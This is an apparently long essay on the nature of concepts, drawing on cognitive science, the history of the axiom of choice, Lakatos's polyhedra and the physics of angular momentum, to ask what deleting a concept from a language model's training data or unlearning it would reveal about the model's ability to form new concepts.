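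The evidence from bookends is different because it concerns category membership. Few people would disagree for long about whether 57 is odd. But adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a lopsided one, so some people get membership wrong even for a defined concept. A person who rejects the lopsided triangle will usually back down once someone counts its sides, but no similar check can settle a disagreement about bookends.

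Armstrong and her colleagues sketched a dual theory that would explain their results, in which a concept has a core that decides what belongs to it and a separate procedure for recognising examples quickly. In Hampton's example, white hair and home baking make a woman a typical grandmother, but she is a grandmother only if she is the mother of a parent. Armstrong and her colleagues were not satisfied with this theory either. They argued that lists of features are too limited to describe the mind's categories in general. Hampton accepts that "grandmother" and "prime number" fall outside prototype theory, the view that people classify things by their similarity to an idealised member. He still thinks the theory covers most everyday concepts.

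So a language model that rates 7 a better example of an odd number than 447 may still know exactly which numbers are odd, just as people do. Its ratings would show little about which numbers it counts as odd.

### Cases nobody has thought of

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked with Wittgenstein, was interested in cases that people haven't yet had to classify. In *Verifiability* (1945), he imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes all the chemical tests for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. He also imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People have used the words "gold" and "cat" for centuries without deciding whether they would apply in such cases. They could add a rule about radiation, but another surprise could always turn up that the new rule doesn't cover. Waismann called this possibility open texture.

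Open texture differs from vagueness. A vague word already has borderline cases. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that nothing settles absolutely whether a man who is 180 centimetres tall counts as tall. A clothes shop can make the word more exact by deciding that "tall" starts at 185 centimetres. "Gold" might have no borderline cases today and still have open texture. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and thought that more exact rules could remove vagueness but not open texture.

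Ambiguity is different again, because a speaker who uses an ambiguous word such as "bank" usually has one of its meanings in mind. The encyclopedia entry counts vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, because a vague word has many possible precise meanings, but the two can have different effects in practice. Suppose two people disagree about whether hiking is a sport. They may both think a sport has to be strenuous but disagree about how strenuous, which is vagueness. Or one may care about effort and the other about whether there are rules, which makes "sport" ambiguous.

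A definition can remove vagueness but leave open texture, the possibility of unforeseen cases that it doesn't settle. A law that defines a child as anyone under eighteen is exact enough for schools to use, but it wasn't written to cover a girl who was frozen at twelve and revived thirty years later. "Even number" seems safer, since no unexpected whole number will turn up. But if a tester invents a strange enough case for a concept like "child", there is no agreed answer to mark a response against, because people who have the concept haven't settled one.

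### Different versions of a penguin

McCloskey and Glucksberg found disagreement at the edges of categories. Hampton likewise places the disagreement at the boundary, and describes the centre as well established and agreed. Louis Marti, Shengyi Wu, Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for differences in how people think about ordinary things such as penguins.

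The researchers tested concepts of animals and well-known American politicians. Some participants compared items, such as by deciding whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Others judged which features an item has. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people whose answers followed the same pattern, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Because a sample will miss rare patterns, they also applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. They estimated that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of its meaning in the population. Participants didn't notice this variation and tended to overestimate how many other people would agree with them.

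These may not all be different concepts. Two people can disagree about whether penguins are heavy and still agree about which birds are penguins. The problem is more obvious with politicians, since voters who disagree about whether a president is honest are disagreeing about the same man. Fodor would say that in each case people have the same concept but different beliefs.

Either way, "the concept of a penguin" is less definite than it sounds. Hampton, in *Concepts in Human Adults*, describes how a psychologist might study the concept of a cat by asking a random sample of competent speakers what they know about cats and keeping whatever most of them say. The result is a useful summary, but it may not exactly match any one person's concept. A language model learns from text by people whose versions of a concept differ, so an experimenter who removes one version may leave others in place.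 A tester who marks answers against her own version has a similar problem, especially if, like the participants, she thinks nearly everyone shares it.

### Pet fish

Prototype theory also has trouble with phrases. People constantly combine concepts in new ways and understand the result. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", presumably a flashlight for catching trout. If concepts are prototypes, the prototype of a combination should be derivable from the prototypes of its parts.

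"Pet fish" is the standard counterexample. A typical pet is furry and affectionate, like a dog, and a typical fish is grey and lives in a river, like a trout. A typical pet fish, such as a guppy or a goldfish, is small and brightly coloured and lives in a tank, and none of these features comes from the typical pet or the typical fish.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made the objection more formally in 1981. They considered a rule from fuzzy logic, which lets things belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. Under this rule, a thing belongs to a combined category only as much as it belongs to the part it fits worse. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.4 and a fish to degree 0.7, the rule makes it a pet fish only to degree 0.4. But people think a guppy is an excellent pet fish.

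Fodor concluded that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts combine and prototypes don't. He also pointed to phrases that have no prototype, such as "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists". People understand the phrase without knowing what such a grandmother is typically like.

Hampton replied that people do build a prototype for the combination, using what they know. They merge the features of pets and fish, drop the ones that clash, such as fur, and add others from experience, such as the tank. This fits how people behave fairly well. People also don't always treat combinations as simple overlaps. For example, some accept an activity as one of the "sports which are games" even though they wouldn't call it a game on its own. But Fodor could answer that someone who has never seen a fish tank understands "pet fish" just as well as a guppy owner does. If so,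 the tank isn't part of what the words contribute, and a theory of how people picture pet fish doesn't explain how they understand the phrase.

The dual theory offers another solution. The cores of "pet" and "fish" combine, so a pet fish is a fish that is a pet, and the prototypes only help people recognise one. This deals with both the guppy and the dentists' grandmothers. But prototypes then no longer determine what falls under a concept, and the theory still needs an account of the core. Laurence and Margolis prefer a compromise in which the core is one of Fodor's atoms, so a concept can have a typical example even though it isn't built from one.

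## Concepts that took shape over centuries

Benson-Tilsen's example of a slowly forming idea is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians relied on for more than thirty years before anyone wrote it down. The example comes from the field where concepts seem most likely to be small and complete, because mathematicians need exact terms, while people can use words like "pet" and "furniture" loosely without much going wrong.

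An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof and use to prove other things. A set is a collection of things, and the axiom of choice is the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. If the sets are three boxes of objects, this is obvious, since you can reach into each box and take something out. Under the axiom, the same holds for infinitely many boxes.

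An example from Bertrand Russell shows why anyone would need to assume the axiom of choice. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025) retells it with a billionaire who owns infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. He tells his butler to display one shoe from each pair, and when the butler asks which, he says the left one. The next day he wants one sock from each pair, but the two socks in a pair are exactly alike, so he can't give the butler a rule. Under the axiom of choice, a selection of socks exists anyway, even though nobody can describe it. The axiom isn't needed for the shoes, because "the left one" already describes a selection.

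### Who had the axiom of choice?

Gregory Moore's history of the axiom of choice divides the period before 1904 into four steps, as described in Haack's (2016) review of the book, *Zermelo's Axiom of Choice*. At first, mathematicians picked arbitrary members from only finitely many sets, as Euclid did, which needs no special axiom. Later they made infinitely many choices by a rule that they stated, and then by a rule that they could have stated but didn't. In 1821, for example, Augustin-Louis Cauchy wanted to prove that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero. He cut the interval into equal parts, kept a part where the curve was below zero at one end and above it at the other, and repeated the process on that part without end. Several parts might qualify, and he didn't say which to keep, but he could have specified the leftmost.

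Georg Cantor took the last step in 1871, when he made infinitely many choices for which no rule was possible. He was comparing two definitions of continuity for a function at a number x. Under the first, the function's value stays as close as you like to its value at x, provided you stay close enough to x. Under the second, whenever a sequence of numbers approaches x, the function's values at those numbers approach its value at x.

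Cantor showed that the definitions agree. The difficult half of the proof starts with a function that fails the first definition at x. This means that for some gap, say a tenth, you can find numbers as close to x as you like where the function's value differs from its value at x by at least a tenth. You can pick one such number within 1 of x, another within 1/2, another within 1/3, and so on. These numbers close in on x, but the function's values don't close in on its value at x, so the function fails the second definition too.

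The problem is how to pick a number at each stage. There may be infinitely many suitable numbers, with no smallest one, and no rule selects one for every possible function. As Blass and Kulshreshtha explain, the standard axioms without choice can't prove this half of the result, so Cantor was relying on an extra assumption without noticing it.

It is hard to say whether Cantor had the concept. He could use the principle to prove theorems, but he couldn't state it, doubt it or say which of his proofs depended on it. By 1890, Giuseppe Peano had identified the principle well enough to reject it. In a proof about differential equations, he remarked that one can't make an arbitrary choice infinitely many times, and he gave a definite rule instead.

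Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove Cantor's 1883 claim that the members of any set can be put in an order in which every non-empty part has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers doesn't work, because there is no first negative number, but the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on does. Zermelo showed that if the axiom is true, every set has an order like this. In the final chapter of his history, Moore (1982) describes the axiom as an attempt to state an assumption that had been implicit.

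Many mathematicians disliked the assumption once it was stated explicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue argued that a mathematical object exists only if someone can define it uniquely, and the axiom doesn't define anything. But some of the critics had already relied on it. Lebesgue's theory of measure, which extends the idea of length to complicated sets, needs the measures of an infinite sequence of separate pieces to add up to the measure of the whole. Proving that they do requires some form of the axiom.

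Stating the axiom therefore didn't show people where they had been using it. Haack reports that Moore gave this as one reason most mathematicians still missed its significance in 1918. Over the next two decades Wacław Sierpiński, Alfred Tarski and others in Warsaw worked out which results depended on it. In 1924 Tarski and Stefan Banach used it to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that if the other axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when this one is added. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it can't be proved from the other axioms.

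Quanta Magazine's *Why Math's Final Axiom Proved So Controversial* recounts that mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice largely because it was useful. They are still working out what depends on it. For example, the axiom implies that dividing a set into parts never produces more parts than the set has members, but nobody knows whether this seemingly obvious principle is equivalent to the axiom or weaker. If having the concept required knowing exactly which theorems need the axiom, nobody would have it yet.

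### Explicit and inexplicit ideas

Benson-Tilsen's distinction between explicit and inexplicit ideas describes this history better than a yes-or-no answer about who had the concept. An idea is explicit to the extent that a mind can relate it to its other ideas when they are relevant, and inexplicit to the extent that the mind uses it without being able to do this. For example, he can now type his computer password much more easily than he can say it, but the opposite was true when he made it up.

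Cantor's proof relied on the principle of choice without stating it. Once Zermelo stated the principle, other mathematicians could compare it with their own proofs, look for weaker versions and ask what would happen if it were false.

But a formula doesn't make an idea explicit for everyone who can read it and copy it out perfectly. Benson-Tilsen could define each term in the formula for the Lefschetz number, yet he felt that he didn't really know what it meant, and he didn't see that it led to the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem. Roughly, the formula assigns a number to any continuous way of moving the points of a shape around within that shape. According to the theorem, for a large class of shapes, if the number isn't zero then at least one point stays where it was. For example, when you turn a globe, the number for its surface is 2, and the poles stay put.

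Benson-Tilsen counts both cases as partial inexplicitness, which fits his definition because Cantor and the reader of the formula each lack connections that a fuller understanding would have. But the two would perform very differently on an exam. Cantor in 1871 could have produced the proof but not the axiom, while the reader could produce the formula but not use it.

An idea can also be fairly explicit in two places without anyone connecting them. Group theory came partly from algebra, where Évariste Galois studied rearrangements of the solutions of an equation, and partly from geometry, where Felix Klein studied the movements that leave a space's structure unchanged. Galois's rearrangements and Klein's movements each form a group, which means that doing one after another gives one already in the collection, and each can be undone.

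The equation x³ = 2 has three solutions if you allow complex numbers. There are six ways to rearrange them, and any equation with fractions as coefficients that holds among the solutions still holds after each rearrangement. An equilateral triangle also has six symmetries, which are three rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and three reflections. Each symmetry rearranges the three corners in a different way, so the two groups have the same structure. Once mathematicians had a general concept of a group, they could prove a result for all groups and apply it to both of these. For example, the size of any group inside a larger finite group must divide the size of the larger group. Four does not divide six, so no four of the triangle's symmetries form a group, and no four of the rearrangements do either.

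The general definition of a group covers both the triangle and the equation because it mentions neither, though this makes it look thinner than the ideas it replaced. Someone who knows only about rearranging solutions won't learn from that alone that the same theorem applies to triangles. Galois clearly had much of the concept of a group, and even used the word, but he had no way to see that Klein would be working on the same thing forty years later.

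### What counts as a polyhedron

Mathematicians changed what they meant by "polyhedron" over time. A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed that for the cube and other polyhedra, the number of corners (V) minus the number of edges (E) plus the number of faces (F) is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) tells what happened next as a conversation between a teacher and well-informed pupils, with the real history in footnotes.

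The teacher gives a proof from Cauchy. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. This removes one face, so V − E + F should now be 1. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Then remove the triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so V − E + F is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

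The pupils then think of shapes for which the total isn't 2. Each time, someone answers that the shape isn't really a polyhedron and produces a definition that excludes it.

| Shape | V − E + F | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two triangular pyramids sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge |
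| Two triangular pyramids sharing only a corner | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | There is a route from any face to any other that avoids the corners |
| Kepler's "urchin", with twelve star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a face meet only at its corners |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point, at least one plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | Every edge has two ends |

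One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem true by definition and therefore pointless. The mathematician Richard Baltzer proposed nearly the same definition in 1860, apparently seriously.

Lakatos simplified the order of events. Louis Poinsot, for example, had pointed out the problem with the urchin before Cauchy published his proof. But the footnotes show that real mathematicians did argue like this. Simon Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube after seeing crystals in a friend's collection that had other crystals inside them. August Möbius introduced the conditions about edges and routes in 1865 to exclude the joined pyramids. In 1890, Ernest de Jonquières was still explaining why a picture frame wasn't a true polyhedron.

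Delta, the pupil who keeps producing definitions, denies that he is narrowing the concept and says the others are stretching it. His opponent Alpha complains that the old concept seems to have as many hidden clauses as there are counterexamples. Alpha's view is more convincing, because it is hard to believe that Euler's concept already contained a condition about planes and picture frames. The counterexamples look more like Waismann's cases of open texture, which earlier use of the word hadn't settled.

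According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the equation (vertices − edges + faces = 2) turned out to pick out the polyhedra that have the same overall form as a sphere. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, explain that a rubber cube inflates into a ball, whereas a rubber picture frame inflates into a ring. Even the cylinder fits the equation once a straight line drawn down its side from top to bottom makes the side a proper face, because the total is then 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

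The Lefschetz formula gives this same 2 for the turning globe, because for movements like that one it gives V − E + F for the surface. For a ring it gives 0, and you can indeed turn a ring about its centre so that every point on it moves. A student might know both Euler's equation and Lefschetz's formula for years without noticing this connection.

*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* objects to Lakatos crediting changes like these to his method of proofs and refutations. The axiom of choice supports the objection, because Zermelo introduced it as a premise he needed for a proof, not to repair a definition after a counterexample.

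### Hardness and its tests

Mathematicians eventually reached an exact statement about polyhedra, though it wasn't quite about what Euler had in mind. The philosopher Mark Wilson argues in *Wandering Significance* (2006) that many concepts in science and ordinary life never become that exact and work well anyway. He thinks such a concept is often like an atlas. No flat map shows the whole earth accurately, but each map in a set can be accurate for one region, and readers can move from one to the next where they overlap. Similarly, the word "hard" has many local uses, each suited to certain materials and purposes. People tend to assume that learning the word means grasping a single property that it stands for everywhere, and they move between its uses without noticing that the property has changed.

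Engineers measure hardness in several ways, and Quality Magazine's *Back to Basics Hardness Testing* describes two of the main types. An indentation test, such as Brinell's or Vickers's, measures how well a material resists a permanent change of shape. A machine presses a ball or a shaped diamond into the material, and the engineer compares the force with the size of the dent. In a scratch test, a material is harder than any material it can scratch. Mineralogists use this test to rank minerals from talc up to diamond.

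In Albert Shore's test, a small diamond-tipped hammer fell ten inches onto the specimen, and the engineer read off how high it bounced. Quality Magazine notes that the reading is technically a measure of elasticity. The test works well for comparing pieces of steel, because harder steel absorbs less of the blow in making a dent. It works badly for comparing steel with rubber, because the hammer can bounce higher off rubber than off soft steel, even though rubber isn't harder. Rubber manufacturers need another test, which measures how far a point sinks in while someone presses it, because rubber usually recovers when the point comes out.

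The different measures of hardness are related, so "hard" isn't simply ambiguous in the way "bank" is. An engineer who knows a steel's Brinell number can look up its approximate Vickers number, whereas knowing the height of a river bank tells you nothing about a loan. The conversion tables differ for different kinds of metal, though, so they work like the overlaps between Wilson's maps. It is vaguely true that all the tests measure resistance to being marked or pushed out of shape, but that doesn't determine whether a material that is easy to scratch and difficult to dent is harder than one that is difficult to scratch and easy to dent.

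Wilson also thinks the order in which people meet new cases can affect how a concept grows. In an earlier paper he imagined islanders who speak English but have never seen an aeroplane. They call it a bird if they first see one flying, but a house if they first find one lying in the jungle with its crew living inside. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that real concepts grow like this, but the tests of hardness make it plausible. Someone who had only worked with rubber might well treat the steelworker's hammer test as a test of something other than hardness.

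### Frege's objection

Gottlob Frege would have considered most of this history irrelevant. In the introduction to *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he argued that what people call the history of a concept is really a history of our knowledge of it, or of what words have meant. It may take centuries of effort to see a concept clearly, but that effort doesn't become part of the concept. He also warned against mistaking an account of how we come to think something for a proof of it, because a proof of Pythagoras's theorem might then have to take account of the phosphorus in our brains.

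The axiom of choice is a good example for Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory* gives Zermelo's 1908 version in one sentence: for any set of non-empty sets that have no members in common, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each. A student can learn that sentence in an afternoon without having heard of Cantor or Peano.

If the history were part of what the axiom says, the axiom would have changed when Cohen published his proof in 1963. He would then have proved nothing about the principle Zermelo had stated, only about some earlier version of it. Lebesgue and Zermelo also could not have disagreed about the axiom unless they meant the same principle. Even Moore's history depends on Zermelo's statement of the axiom, because a historian can say that Cantor used the axiom of choice in 1871 only by comparing Cantor's proof with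 that statement, made thirty-three years later.

The usual reply is that the sentence leaves out most of what someone must know to use it, such as when a proof needs the axiom. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, if all the numbers in an infinite sequence lie between two fixed numbers, you can pick out an infinite part of the sequence that closes in on some number. In the standard proof, you pick one term after another for ever, so it looks just like Cantor's. But the terms come in order, so you can always pick the earliest one that will do. Blass and Kulshreshtha explain that the proof therefore doesn't need the axiom. A student who had memorised the sentence could easily think the proof needs it.

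You also can't learn from the sentence what you would give up by rejecting it. Someone who finds Banach and Tarski's two balls absurd might decide instead that every set of real numbers has a measure, which is incompatible with the axiom. But Blass and Kulshreshtha point out that you could then divide the real numbers into more parts than there are real numbers, which many people would find at least as absurd.

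Frege has a good answer to these examples. The examples are facts about the axiom, and a person can understand a statement without knowing everything that follows from it. A child can know what a prime number is before learning that there are infinitely many. If every consequence were part of the concept, nobody would have any mathematical concepts.

The words in the sentence are a bigger problem for Frege. Constructivist mathematicians say that something exists only if there is a method for finding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes one of them, Errett Bishop, who held that a choice is "implied by the very meaning of existence". On this reading, if each set in a collection has a member, there is already a method for finding one in each, so the axiom adds almost nothing. In standard set theory, the same sentence is a substantial assumption. So you can learn what the axiom is from the sentence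 only if you already know what "there is" and "set" mean to the people using it.

Frege could say that the constructivists have attached a different thought to the same words, and that each thought is exact. That may be true, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which thought it expresses. A student has to learn that from other definitions and proofs, and from seeing what mathematicians allow. Frege is probably right that none of this is part of the axiom's content, but Benson-Tilsen's phrase "smeared out in intellectual history" describes well what the student has to learn.

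Frege's view is much less convincing for hardness. He requires concepts to have sharp boundaries, so he could say that "hard" doesn't express a concept and that only terms like "Vickers hardness" do. But people reason successfully with the ordinary word all the time, including to decide which hardness test to use.

An experimenter who agreed with Frege could identify the axiom of choice by the one sentence that states it, and delete every version of that sentence from a model's training data. The data would still contain Cantor's proof, in which one picks a number within 1 of x, then another within 1/2, and so on.

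## What deleting a concept from training data would delete

Angular momentum also has a short formula, L = r × p, and deleting it would leave at least as much behind. Here r is an arrow from a chosen point to the body, and p is the body's momentum, an arrow in the direction of motion whose length is the mass times the speed. The cross product, ×, gives a third arrow at right angles to both, whose length equals the area of the parallelogram with sides r and p. For a given distance and speed, L is largest when the body moves straight across the line that joins it to the chosen point, and zero when it moves along that line.

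Physicists can write angular momentum without a cross product. For a body of mass m moving in a flat plane, with the chosen point at the origin, L = m(x·v_y − y·v_x), where x and y give the body's position and v_x and v_y are how fast x and y are changing. A reference page from the University of Mississippi gives a version of this formula alongside the cross product. A filter that looked for r × p would miss this formula.

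### What a table of orbits contains

The second form also leads to a law about planets. Put the sun at the origin and a planet at (x, y). In a short time t, the planet moves to (x + v_x·t, y + v_y·t), and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out a thin triangle. A triangle with corners at the origin, (a, b) and (c, d) has an area of ½(ad − bc), so the area of this one is

½[x(y + v_y·t) − y(x + v_x·t)] = ½(x·v_y − y·v_x)t.

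Dividing by t gives the area swept per unit time, L/(2m). The online reference work nLab instead defines angular momentum as twice the mass times this rate.

We still need to show that L doesn't change. The rate of change of x·v_y − y·v_x is x·a_y − y·a_x, where a_x and a_y are the two parts of the planet's acceleration. The sun pulls the planet straight towards the origin, so a_x = −kx and a_y = −ky for some number k. Then x·a_y − y·a_x = −kxy + kxy = 0. L therefore stays the same, so the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is Kepler's second law.

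The equal-area rule holds even when nothing pulls on the body. Sparavigna suggests showing students a particle moving in a straight line at a steady speed, and drawing lines to it from a fixed point off to one side. The lines drawn at the start and end of each second form a triangle with the particle's path. These triangles all have the same base and height, so their areas are equal. A car on a straight road therefore has angular momentum about a tree beside the road. Benson-Tilsen wanted to keep discussion of ordinary momentum in the training data, but the equal-area rule follows from steady motion in a straight line.

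When a planet is nearest to the sun or farthest from it, it moves at right angles to the line between them, so L/m is its distance times its speed. The table gives distances in millions of kilometres and speeds in kilometres per second.

| Planet | Nearest: distance, speed | Farthest: distance, speed | Distance × speed, nearest | Distance × speed, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 46.0, 58.97 | 69.818, 38.86 | 2,712.6 | 2,713.1 |
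| Earth | 147.095, 30.29 | 152.1, 29.29 | 4,455.5 | 4,455.0 |
| Mars | 206.65, 26.5 | 249.261, 21.97 | 5,476.2 | 5,476.3 |

The distances and speeds come from Aye's *Planetary Fact Sheets*, a copy of NASA's archived figures. NASA's *Welcome to Perihelion* gives the same distances for the earth, rounded to 147 and 152 million kilometres. Mercury moves about 50 per cent faster at its nearest point than at its farthest, yet the two products of distance and speed differ by only 0.02 per cent, which rounding could explain. As another check, dividing the area inside the earth's orbit by the number of seconds in a year and doubling the result gives 4,455.1.

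Astronomers probably calculated the speeds from the shape of each orbit, so the match isn't independent evidence for Kepler's law. This also makes angular momentum harder to remove from the training data, because a table calculated using an idea can contain the idea's consequences without mentioning it. A model would still have to work out that it should multiply the two columns, and then connect the result to skaters.

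### From spinning tops to the cross product

Newton wrote in the *Principia* that a top keeps spinning until the air slows it, and that the planets, which meet less resistance, keep moving for much longer. He also proved Kepler's equal-area law. According to Sparavigna, many later scientists thought of the conservation of angular momentum mainly as this law about areas. In 1746 Daniel Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler both proved that angular momentum is conserved for a small mass sliding along a smooth tube in a horizontal plane.

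Euler went on to study solid bodies. *Complex rotation with internal dissipation* dates his equations for a freely turning body to about 1760. He could write one equation for each of three axes, so he didn't need a cross product. He was also guided by an analogy with pushing a body along, where the body's mass determines how quickly the force changes its speed. For turning, the force's turning effect (now called torque) replaces the force, and a quantity Euler named the moment of inertia replaces the mass. To find it, you multiply each bit of the body's mass by the square of its distance from the axis and add up the results. For a wheel on a fixed axle, multiplying the moment of inertia by the rate of turning gives the angular momentum, just as multiplying mass by velocity gives ordinary momentum.

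In 1803 Louis Poinsot represented a rotation by a line segment at right angles to it. William Rankine defined angular momentum in roughly the modern way in 1858, as a line with a length and a direction, and credited the name to R. B. Hayward. English writers had previously called it "momentum of rotation". Sparavigna takes these three claims from Wikipedia, so they are less secure than the rest. Joseph-Louis Lagrange used the components of the cross product in 1773 to study tetrahedra, and William Rowan Hamilton's 1843 product of quaternions, a kind of four-part number, contained the cross product. William Clifford separated it out as a product of two vectors in 1878, and Josiah Willard Gibbs was using the notation u × v by 1881.

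It is hard to say which of these dates is when the concept arrived. Even the date of Euler's general law, that torque changes angular momentum, is uncertain. Sparavigna gives 1736, but others give 1775.

### Four widths of deletion

The narrowest deletion an experimenter could make would remove only the concept's name and its synonyms. Wider deletions would also remove every statement of the idea, then the later ideas that depend on it, and finally the earlier ideas that people used to develop it.

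Even the names are difficult to find. Sparavigna quotes an English mechanics textbook of 1822 that calls torques "momentums" and gives Euler's law for a turning body without using the modern term. A model's success after this deletion would show little, since thousands of textbook explanations would remain with only a word missing. Failure would be more informative, since it would mean the model couldn't use an idea that its training data explained repeatedly. But the tester would have to ask about skaters and planets, because a model might fail a question containing the words "angular momentum" only because it didn't know the term.

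Deleting every statement of angular momentum means removing both formulas, the explanation of why skaters speed up, and the code that keeps a crate tumbling in a video game. The data would still contain many later ideas that depend on the concept. For example, a manual might describe how a gyroscope's axis moves at right angles to the push, and a physics paper might give an electron's spin in units that make sense only for angular momentum. A model that succeeded would show that it can reconstruct an idea from its consequences. Failure would count somewhat against the model, because the data would contain so many clues.

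The next deletion removes those later ideas too, including spin, gyroscopes and torque. Torque is hard to classify, because it is a later idea if it means the rate at which angular momentum changes, but people were balancing levers thousands of years before Euler. The experimenter would also have to remove a lot of chemistry, since chemists classify the orbitals of electrons by their angular momentum. Success would now be impressive, because the model would have got from ordinary mechanics to an idea that nobody had given it in finished form, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen originally wanted to test. Failure would be hard to interpret, because a model that has lost so much physics may be bad at physics in general. The experimenter could check this by training a second model with an equal amount of unrelated physics missing, such as optics, and comparing how well the two models solve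 problems about collisions.

The widest deletion also removes the earlier ideas. A model trained without the cross product would be in Euler's position, and one trained without Kepler's law of equal areas would be worse off than Newton, who had that law to start from. If a model found angular momentum without either, this would be strong evidence that it can form new concepts, provided the experimenter had also dealt with the tables of orbits. We would learn almost nothing from a failure, since no physicist has had to find angular momentum under those conditions.

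### Where a forget-closure stops

In *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), the independent researcher Robert Yang tried to specify exactly what an experimenter should remove to test whether language models can produce new knowledge or only recombine what they have memorised. Yang proposed starting with a trained model and using unlearning, which changes the model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. An experimenter who filtered the training data instead would have to make the same decision about what to remove.

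In Yang's procedure, the experimenter chooses a result, such as a theorem, and lists everything that could lead a model back to it, which Yang calls the forget-closure. The experimenter makes the model unlearn the whole list, gives it some permitted axioms and tools, and asks it to derive the result again. A separate program then checks the answer. Yang's paper reports no experiments.

The forget-closure has five parts. To apply them to angular momentum, we need a result, so take the law that angular momentum stays constant.

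| Part of the forget-closure | Example for angular momentum |
|---|---|
| Direct statements, proofs and code | L = r × p, and a proof that L stays constant |
| Paraphrases | A skater has a fixed amount of turning, so she spins faster with her arms in |
| Lemmas and building blocks that entail the result | A pull towards a point has no turning effect about that point |
| Longer chains of reasoning that lead to it | Kepler's equal areas, plus the fact that a planet sweeps out area at the rate L/2m |
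| Other formulations that give the same answers | m(x·v_y − y·v_x) |

There is no natural point at which to stop deleting lemmas and longer chains of reasoning. The few-line proof that a planet's L stays constant needed only Newton's second law, a force towards the sun and a basic rule of calculus. All of these lead to the result, so they seem to belong in the forget-closure. But Yang also wants to give the model axioms from outside the forget-closure and have it derive the result. Any axioms that imply the result start a chain of reasoning that leads to it, so the definition, taken literally, would remove the axioms from any trial in which the model could succeed.

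One of Yang's examples has a similar problem. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm searches a text for a string of letters without going back over letters it has already read. Suppose it is looking for "ababac" and has matched "ababa", but the next letter is wrong. The last three letters it matched, "aba", are also the first three of the string, so it can keep those and carry on. A prefix function records how many letters can be kept at each point. Yang suggests unlearning the algorithm and all the explanations it depends on, then having the model work out a fast search from first principles, for example by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the main idea of the algorithm, so Yang's first principles include something that the forget-closure should have removed.

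The best defence of Yang's method is that an experimenter can declare where the forget-closure stops. This works fairly well in mathematics. The experimenter publishes a list of permitted axioms and a list of missing lemmas, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of the model's proof. A success would show that the model can get from these axioms to this theorem without those lemmas, which is worth knowing even if someone else would have chosen different lists.

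The defence works less well for concepts. You can ask a model to prove a theorem without giving away the proof, but if you ask it to prove that m(x·v_y − y·v_x) stays constant, you have already given it the concept. To test whether it can form the concept, you would have to give it problems about planets and skaters and see whether it introduces the quantity itself. Yang suggests that in physics an experimenter could remove an established equation and ask the model to derive it from fundamental laws, but acknowledges that this would need a carefully chosen forget-closure and its own way of checking answers.

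Yang also wants to check for leakage, meaning knowledge that the unlearning failed to remove. One check uses questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. But a model that can derive the missing result should be able to answer them too, even if it remembers nothing. For example, it could work out from Newton's laws how fast a skater will spin. The check might then disqualify the models that the trial is supposed to find. A tester could reduce this problem by demanding an immediate answer, since recalling a result probably takes a model less time than deriving it. Yang's other checks look for traces of the result inside the model and test whether a little retraining brings it back.

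### A dilemma and three replies

The difficulty with angular momentum can be put as an argument.

1. Every deletion either leaves the concept within easy reach or removes what any inventor would have needed.
2. If the concept is within easy reach, a model's success shows little.
3. If the deletion removes what any inventor would have needed, a model's failure shows little.
4. So no deletion makes both success and failure informative.

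Even if this argument is sound, the experiment still has some use. A sceptic who expects the model to fail should agree to a narrow deletion, because failure would then be stronger evidence that the model doesn't understand the concept, while someone who expects it to succeed should agree to a wide one.

But the first premise is false, because an idea can be possible to reach without being easy, as it was for Euler. The problem is finding a deletion that leaves the model in a similar position. There are at least three ways to try.

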